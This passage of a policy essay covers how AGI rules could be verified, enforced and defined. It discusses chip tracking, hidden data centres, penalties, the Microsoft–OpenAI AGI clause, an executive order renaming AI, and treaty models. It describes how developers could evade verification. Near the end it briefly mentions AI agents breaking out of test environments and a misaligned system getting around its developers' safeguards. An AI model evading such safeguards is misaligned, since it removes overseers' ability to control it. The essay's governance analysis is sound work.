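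The fifth step is the least secure. Nobody has a proven way to stop a developer from inventing a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot, and researchers have already fooled some earlier methods of this kind. One defence is to make developers commit to their training data before they start, but it is unclear how to do that for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts produce much of the data. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features, and Shavit would have to exempt some chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, so a determined cheat would use those.

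### What is ready now

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart, but most of the other methods they studied need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about six largely independent kinds of check. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Security features inside chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use can probably be evaded until the technology improves considerably.

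Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make such verification possible. They are more hopeful about separate monitoring devices than about new circuits inside AI chips. A rival state would struggle to trust such circuits, because examining the entire structure of an advanced chip destroys it. Separate devices can be simpler, and both sides can help to build them, perhaps within months. Chips that securely count their own operations would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of them were in use. The H100 chip already has counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, not for catching an owner who falsifies them.

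*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a separate device that would record a hash and a time for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches that traffic. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that tools of this general kind could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

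Even a good system leaves a margin of error. In "compute accounting", a company reports what its chips did, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed and cannot account for 5% of their time. Over 100 days, that time would allow 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

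States that don't trust the devices have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could let each other see everything their chips run, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would work with today's technology, but it would also stop their useful work, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

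The IAEA measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The agency tries to inspect often enough to detect the diversion of that much material in time, so the schedule also depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. This would take 7–10 days with plutonium metal, but one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel.

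Even this number involves judgement. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that 8 kilograms is not the minimum for a bomb and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. Any change is therefore politically sensitive.

The significant quantity is still a proxy tied to a physical need, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and cite a correlation of over 95% between compute and scores on standard benchmarks. That is good evidence that more compute usually produces a better model, but it doesn't show how much compute an AGI needs. A regulator could borrow the IAEA's wording and set the limit at the amount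 of compute for which a dangerous system "cannot be excluded". This would avoid the need to define AGI precisely, but somebody would have to show that smaller runs were safe and could not rely on a law of physics to do so.

The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **Algorithms improve.** A clever bomb designer can save some plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. If AGI has a minimum, nobody knows what it is.
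- **Computation can be spread out.** Several sites with a few thousand chips each might train one model together. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency.
- **Models can be copied.** Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, while a stolen model is still on the owner's computers. Shavit notes that copies could spread undetected and run on consumer hardware.
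- **Chips are not radioactive.** The IAEA can find traces of undeclared nuclear work in samples from the environment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the lack of any such signal among the limits of the comparison.

The IAEA's record is mixed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's overlapping checks with uncovering undeclared enrichment in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, but North Korea then left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. The agency also had to strengthen its methods in the 1990s, after undeclared material was found at undeclared locations in states that had agreed to full inspections. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared ones.

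Few factories can make AI chips, which makes compliance easier to check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Mauricio Baker's argument that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Some of the remaining obstacles are institutional. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Independent researchers could build a public database of AI developments now, but a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre scored low for feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one.

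### The size of a hidden site

Secretly carrying out a run that breaks a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day if it achieves 40% of that rate. The table also shows what happens if better algorithms make the same abilities possible with a tenth of the compute. It assumes that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws a kilowatt.

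| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days | 2.9 million | 290,000 |
| Site for a 100-day run | 29,000 chips, 29 megawatts | 2,900 chips, 2.9 megawatts |
| Site for a 300-day run | 9,600 chips, 9.6 megawatts | 960 chips, 1 megawatt |

The larger 100-day site is big enough for satellites to find unless someone deliberately hides it. After the tenfold improvement, the site falls well below 10 megawatts, the level at which detection becomes unreliable. That improvement would take about two years if the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as estimated in MIRI's proposal. A developer can get part of the same reduction by training for longer, and newer chips shrink the site further. With chips two and a half times as fast as the H100, the 100-day run would need about 11,600 chips before the tenfold improvement and 1,160 after it.

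A legislature could lower the limit to 10^25 FLOP to keep the more efficient run illegal, but that would not make the site easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The roughly one million chips unaccounted for could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days if they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together. This is an extreme case, because the chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

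These figures are a reason to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. If every new chip went into the register, inspectors would have to find existing chips only once, when an agreement began. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot stop someone from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and using them there.

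### Models used only inside companies

A company doesn't need to hide its data centre if the rules don't cover what happens inside it. China's 2023 draft rules covered unreleased systems, but Bello notes that the final version exempted them. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and outsiders learned of this work because OpenAI decided to publish it.

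Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for AI research, and releases only its successor, in September. A regulator who acts only when a model is released would examine nothing until September and would never examine the first model. If that model had crossed a threshold for automating research in February, the company would already have used it to help build the second.

Baker and colleagues point out that testing the company's public products would not reveal this. Satellites would show only a busy data centre. Requiring companies to report large training runs would help, but a model can also become more dangerous after training, when its developer gives it better tools or runs many more copies. The rule would therefore have to cover use as well. A company could report each month what share of its chips ran AI agents on its own research, and inspectors could check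 the figure against its logs.

For its November review of Anthropic, METR relied on non-public data that the company had agreed to share. A regulator would need the right to demand such data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests software that scans the prompts, tool use and answers of AI models for prohibited research. This would monitor the research much more directly, but the scanned records would contain most of a company's trade secrets.

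### Penalties

Detecting a breach matters only if the company then faces consequences. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If officials detect one breach in ten, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €60 million. If courts also overturn half the fines, it falls to €30 million. A company that expects to earn billions by being first might accept that risk.

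A regulator can instead order a company to withdraw a model. This works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the company uses the model only internally, there is nothing on the market to withdraw, so the regulator would need the power to order the company to switch it off.

Export controls can take effect earlier, by keeping chips from a foreign developer before it trains a model. They are poorly suited to domestic developers, although the US government used them in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

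Liability makes a developer pay its victims and gives its insurers a reason to ask about safety before any harm occurs. Liability deters less once the harm exceeds what the company owns. If a company worth €100 billion caused €1 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses from it.

### Why a vague trigger weakens the penalties

People are entitled to know in advance what a law forbids. A US law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including any that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court tried for years to settle the meaning of that phrase case by case, but judges still disagreed, and in Johnson v. United States (2015) the Court struck down that part of the law as too vague. A law that imprisoned people for building AI with "a serious potential risk of escaping control" would be open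 to the same challenge.

Fines can fail for a similar reason. In 2012 the Court set aside a regulator's indecency rulings against two American broadcasters, Fox and ABC, including a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC, because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it broadened its definition of AGI in June and then punished a company for a model released in May. Vagueness does not automatically defeat a fine, though, because courts usually tolerate more of it in rules for businesses than in criminal laws, particularly if a company can ask the regulator for a ruling beforehand.

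A developer may not have to win in court to avoid the rule. If it disputes that its system is an AGI, a judge suspends the penalty, and the case takes two years, the judgment would concern a product that nobody uses, because companies now replace their leading models every few months.

A vague definition also gives officials too much discretion. If nearly any advanced system could count as AGI, they could pursue only companies that had criticised the government. A government might also avoid applying the label to its country's most valuable company, which is just as worrying for safety. Outsiders can't easily prove either kind of favouritism when no public threshold exists, as the dispute over the American action in June showed.

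### Duties that don't depend on what AGI is

Many useful duties avoid these problems because an official can establish a breach without classifying the system:

| Duty | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Register AI chips | An inspector finds an unregistered chip |
| Report training above a set compute threshold | Chip and power records contradict the report |
| Keep training records | The records are missing or do not match the hashes |
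| Train without live internet access | Network logs show outside traffic |
| Be able to stop a system within a set time | The company fails a surprise drill |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Internal messages show that staff knew earlier |
| Admit inspectors | The company refuses |

The last duty, to admit inspectors, supports all the others. Baker and colleagues note that a rule can treat refusal as a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already presume that a state which refuses has something to hide. Refusal is also much easier to prove in court than the existence of an AGI.

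A company could fulfil every duty in the table and still build something dangerous. Inspectors might establish that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but that would not show that 10^26 was a safe limit. Legislators may therefore want a broader power for cases those duties miss. Vague wording is less of a problem in such a power if officials must turn it into a specific order before anyone faces a penalty. For example, when a system "might escape human control", a law could let a regulator order its developer to disconnect a named model from the internet by Friday. The developer would know exactly what to do and could ask a court to review the order. If the law kept the order in force during the review, the model would stay offline while the court considered how dangerous it was.

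## Deciding who certifies and revises the definition

An emergency power to disconnect a dangerous model requires an official with the authority to judge whether a model is dangerous. A rule about AGI likewise requires someone with the authority to certify that a system is AGI, and someone who can revise the definition when it goes out of date. Most published definitions of AGI assign neither role. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI assigned both, and its history shows how much can depend on who holds them.

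### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI had promised to develop for the benefit of all humanity. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this condition through the companies' public statements. Under the original terms, OpenAI itself reportedly decided when it had reached AGI.

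OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would have done little to settle the argument. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

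This protected the investors, who could expect a full return before they lost their rights. But the test depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, so someone would have had to forecast their profits. If the systems had earned $20 billion so far, OpenAI could have argued that they were able to earn the other $80 billion, and Microsoft could have disputed this.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on the result, and Microsoft (2026) announced new terms six months later.

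| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for use in other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
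| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |

The 2025 announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or which definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it. If the definition was still the profit test, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting at least as much as in computer science.

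TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* notes that the earlier contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, a restriction the 2025 agreement lifted. The new agreement still required models to stay within compute thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Both companies had the money and every reason to write a workable definition, but they fell back on compute, the same proxy legislators used.

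Willison concludes from the April terms that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the paper that treats AGI as a contested concept, is more cautious, noting that the public documents do not explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role. Commercial reasons may partly explain the change. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

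Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk. By September 2026, when Greg Brockman said that in his view AGI had arrived, those rights no longer depended on a declaration. The new terms made his remark much less consequential, though nobody has shown that they influenced him.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

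Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, tried to get a court to decide the question. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in California, arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He also argued that OpenAI's board, which had changed after Sam Altman was dismissed and reinstated as chief executive, was no longer independent enough to decide. Musk had an interest in the result too, since he had founded a competitor, xAI, the year before.

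Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI included the "sparks" paper, in which Microsoft researchers called the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The qualifier "yet still incomplete" supports OpenAI's position at least as much as the rest of the phrase supports Musk's. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that GPT-4 was not AGI because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did.

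Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on GPT-4. He filed another in federal court that August. In January 2026, a judge sent to a jury the claims that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. Jurors could decide those claims without defining AGI.

A ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI would have bound the parties, which no researcher's definition can do. But the judge would have had to choose a definition first. Morris and colleagues had rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", while Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 an AGI score of only 27%, so either side could have found research to support its case. The suit also came almost a year after GPT-4's release, too late for a ruling to prevent any harm the model might already have done.

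### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The old term remains in existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants.

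For now, "Super Intelligence" has the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence". A federal statute defines that as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the order, a spam filter is presumably a Super Intelligence, because it decides which emails to hide.

The order also gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the existing one. No proposal seems to have become public by 5 December, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately. Wiley expects the proposal to build on his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. The scope of federal law will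 stay the same unless Congress changes it.

The administration has given two reasons for the new name. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump told the UN "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that a White House fact sheet said the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking. The second reason has some merit, since some AI systems now do things that no person can. But "artificial" normally means "made by people," as in "artificial lake," not "fake."

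The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social media account. The poll did not include the existing name as an option. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% were for "super intelligence" and the rest were for "superior intelligence".

Critics object that "superintelligence" already means something else. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) explains that the term refers to hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If every AI system is called a Super Intelligence, officials will need another term for machines that could overpower their makers.

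The government's new term, Super Intelligence, is easily confused in practice with superintelligence. Six days before the order, Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban on superintelligence, along with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the administration's vocabulary, that department would oversee Super Intelligence while prohibiting superintelligence. Only a space separates the two terms, and the summary of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, already omits it when referring to the government's term.

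The objection is stronger for public debate than for law. A headline such as "Pentagon expands use of super intelligence" could refer to scheduling software or to something frightening, and readers who had seen many such headlines might ignore a real warning. But a statute can define its own terms. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists three characteristics of "artificial superintelligence", which the order doesn't change. The legal danger would arise if Congress later adopted a very broad federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and then passed a law that used the term without narrowing it.

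Wiley also warns that federal language may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has already begun updating its communications.

### Aguilera Briones's audit of definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico and the author of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, designed a way to examine both the content of a definition and the authority behind it. The first part rates the content as high, partial or low on five criteria:

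1. **Test:** Could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
2. **Breadth:** Must a system succeed in very different areas, without its developer choosing them afterwards?
3. **Autonomy:** Does the definition state whether the system has to act on its own?
4. **Comparison:** Does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
5. **Stability:** Would the same result still mean the same thing years later?

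The results for the main approaches were:

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at selected tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
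| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The autonomy score measures how clearly a definition addresses autonomy, so a definition can get full marks by stating that autonomy is unnecessary. Morris and colleagues' definition scores well because it puts autonomy on a separate scale. None of the definitions scores high on stability. For example, the second version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles had a public justification, but scores on it are not comparable with scores on the first.

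The second part of the audit has five questions about authority: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones does not score the answers, because a label such as "partly independent" would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Aguilera Briones also does not treat gaining from the verdict as proof of a bad motive.

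OpenAI can gain from either verdict on its charter definition, because claiming that AGI is near may help it raise money and denying it may help it avoid regulation. It named no one to certify that the definition has been met, and it can revise the wording internally. Google DeepMind's researchers devised the levels of AGI and rated existing systems with them. Hendrycks and colleagues used an existing theory of human abilities that they do not control, but they adapted the tests and scored the models themselves. Outsiders can enter the ARC-AGI competition, but its organisers design the puzzles.

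A definition can therefore be technically good while the wrong people control it. This is the most useful result of the audit, and it doesn't depend on the exact scores.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other assessors would agree. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, scores high for having a reproducible test, but it leaves assessors to choose their own questions, so another assessor could reasonably give it "partial". The lowest-scoring definition is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common statements, and nobody had proposed it in that form.

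More importantly for existential risk, the audit measures how well a definition would settle public disputes about whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger early protection would need different weights, because it should tolerate more false alarms. A legislator who wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore not choose a definition solely because it has the best results in the table.

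### Applying the audit to the clause and the order

Aguilera Briones uses the Microsoft clause as an example, but the paper predates Executive Order 14434. The same five questions apply to both the clause and the order.

| | Clause before October 2025 | Clause from October 2025 to April 2026 | Executive Order 14434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote it?** | OpenAI, then reportedly both companies | Both companies | The president, using Congress's definition of AI |
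| **Who gains?** | OpenAI from an early declaration, Microsoft from a late one | The same | Possibly AI companies, from a more impressive name |
| **Who certifies?** | OpenAI | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | Each agency, in its own documents |
| **Who can check?** | No outsider | The panel, but not the public | Anyone can compare the order with the statute |
| **Who may revise?** | Both companies | Both companies | The president for the order, Congress for the statute |

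The expert panel was an improvement because OpenAI no longer had the final word and independent experts could check its declaration of AGI. But the public could not read the whole contract or appeal. That may be acceptable for a dispute about revenue, but if a government used the same declaration to trigger safety duties, people outside the contract would depend on a test they could not see.

The order does better on several questions because its text is public and elected officials can change it. But its definition is still useless for identifying dangerous AI, whoever has authority over it, because it treats a spam filter the same as a machine that could escape human control.

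The June order on cyber capabilities uses a test that is at least related to a real danger, but the National Security Agency keeps the test secret. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the agency will inform developers and researchers of its classifications "as appropriate".

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles revision

Chemists can invent new poisons faster than diplomats can list them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by combining a broad ban with lists that its members can amend.

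The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making one, unless people intend it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what countries must declare and what inspectors examine. Chlorine is on none of them because water companies and factories use it all the time, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had done so.

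A single negative vote at an amendment conference can block a change to the ban itself, but the schedules are easier to change. The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal and its executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no country objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a country objects, the members decide together.

They first used this power after a March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the schedules. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. The broad ban had already made the weapon illegal, so the outdated schedules left a gap only in monitoring.

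A treaty on AI could copy this structure. It could ban developing any system that people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down, and use amendable lists of compute thresholds, test results and training methods to decide what developers must declare. Countries would not have to agree on the meaning of AGI. An international body could propose changes to the lists, but the members would still have to approve them.

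The comparison is limited because the chemical ban depends on people's intentions, while a developer can lose control of an AI without meaning to. An AI ban would also have to cover recklessness, so that a sincere belief in the system's safety was not a complete defence. Laboratories can also identify sarin far more reliably than they can tell whether a model can replicate itself.

Speed would also be a problem. The Novichok change took effect 27 months after the attack. If the length of tasks AI agents can manage doubles every seven months, as Bengio and colleagues reported, it grows about fourteenfold in that time. An AI treaty would need a way to amend its lists within weeks, perhaps through temporary changes that lapse unless the members confirm them.

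### Adopting a standard definition

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terms, already defines AGI as an AI system that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance. A note adds that people often use the term for a system that can do every task a human can. The standard lists no tasks, does not specify what counts as satisfactory, and gives nobody the power to certify a system. It has not ended the disputes over the definition, which suggests that publishing another one would not end them either.

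A widely used standard would let forecasters compare their estimates and let an audit in one country count in another. Small countries would not have to write and maintain their own tests.

Aguilera Briones accepts these benefits but worries about countries adopting a foreign definition they cannot question. The 19 countries in a Latin American index of AI produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. They have little influence over the companies and standards bodies that write the definitions. If a foreign laboratory narrowed its definition, a country that had copied it into law could lose part of its protection without a vote in its parliament.

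The proposed remedy, "definitional sovereignty", is the ability to examine a definition, dispute how others apply it and refuse a revision. A country can have this ability while using an international standard. Aguilera Briones adds that a domestic ministry could also write a definition to suit a favoured national company, so replacing a foreign author with a local one is not enough. The paper discloses that this argument supports Aguilera Briones's wider research programme, but the argument is sound on its merits.

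A standard definition is most useful where a right or duty depends on the word itself, as in the old Microsoft contract or the UN panel's proposal to certify AGI. It is less useful for preventing catastrophe, because AGI is only a proxy for danger. Waiting for agreement on a definition could delay government action by years and would bring little benefit.

### Regulating capabilities and harms instead

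A government could leave AGI undefined and directly regulate the capabilities that worry it, such as automating AI research, breaking into well-protected computers or resisting shutdown. Despite its title, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* doesn't rule this out. Aguilera Briones argues for defining AGI first only when a decision depends on the label, and says that research on deception, human oversight and dangerous capabilities can proceed without a definition.

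This approach also suits the way AI develops, because a law with separate tests can address each danger as it appears. A dispute about one test does not have to suspend the duties attached to the others.

If a framework replaces AGI with a specific capability, such as automated research, someone still has to decide what counts as that capability, certify the result and revise the test. A specific capability can also be as easy to redefine as AGI, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its threshold for chemical and biological weapons after a model appeared to reach it. But the arguments are narrower, because experts can check whether an AI completed a research project without help more easily than they can check whether it is generally intelligent.

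A list of capabilities will also miss dangers nobody has thought of. The chemical weapons model partly addresses this by adding a broad prohibition to its list, but officials will need judgement to apply that prohibition, and developers will need a right of appeal.

### Dropping AGI as an object of policy

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). He argues that fears of extinction depend on mistaken ideas: that a machine could have unlimited general intelligence, that it would develop a will of its own, and that intelligence alone would give it power over the physical world. In his view, governments should deal with particular uses of AI through laws suited to them, such as copyright law or the rules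 for medical products.

Some of this is persuasive. Intelligence alone does not supply electricity, build factories or win every conflict, and arguments about superintelligence sometimes leave out the steps between a clever plan and its success. Governments can also use a vague threat to justify almost any power. The surveillance and military strikes in MIRI's draft treaty would be very hard to defend if the danger were not real.

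*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives a different reason to drop the term, arguing that the focus on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. It identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including an "Illusion of Consensus", in which people who use the same word appear to agree when they don't. This argument is about the aims of research, so someone who accepted it could still want strict rules for dangerous systems.

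Mueller's stronger conclusion does not follow from the vagueness of the word. The danger Carlsmith describes requires only a misaligned system that plans well enough to get around its developers' safeguards, not unlimited intelligence or a human-like will. Calling this a programming error may be accurate, but it doesn't make the error easier to correct. When AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, people could see that the safeguards had failed without classifying the agents as AGI.

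Laws on particular uses would also leave a gap. Copyright and medical regulators have little reason to inspect a model that a company uses only for its own AI research. Even if a legislature followed Mueller's advice and removed "AGI" from every bill, it would still have to decide who may inspect that model and order the company to switch it off.
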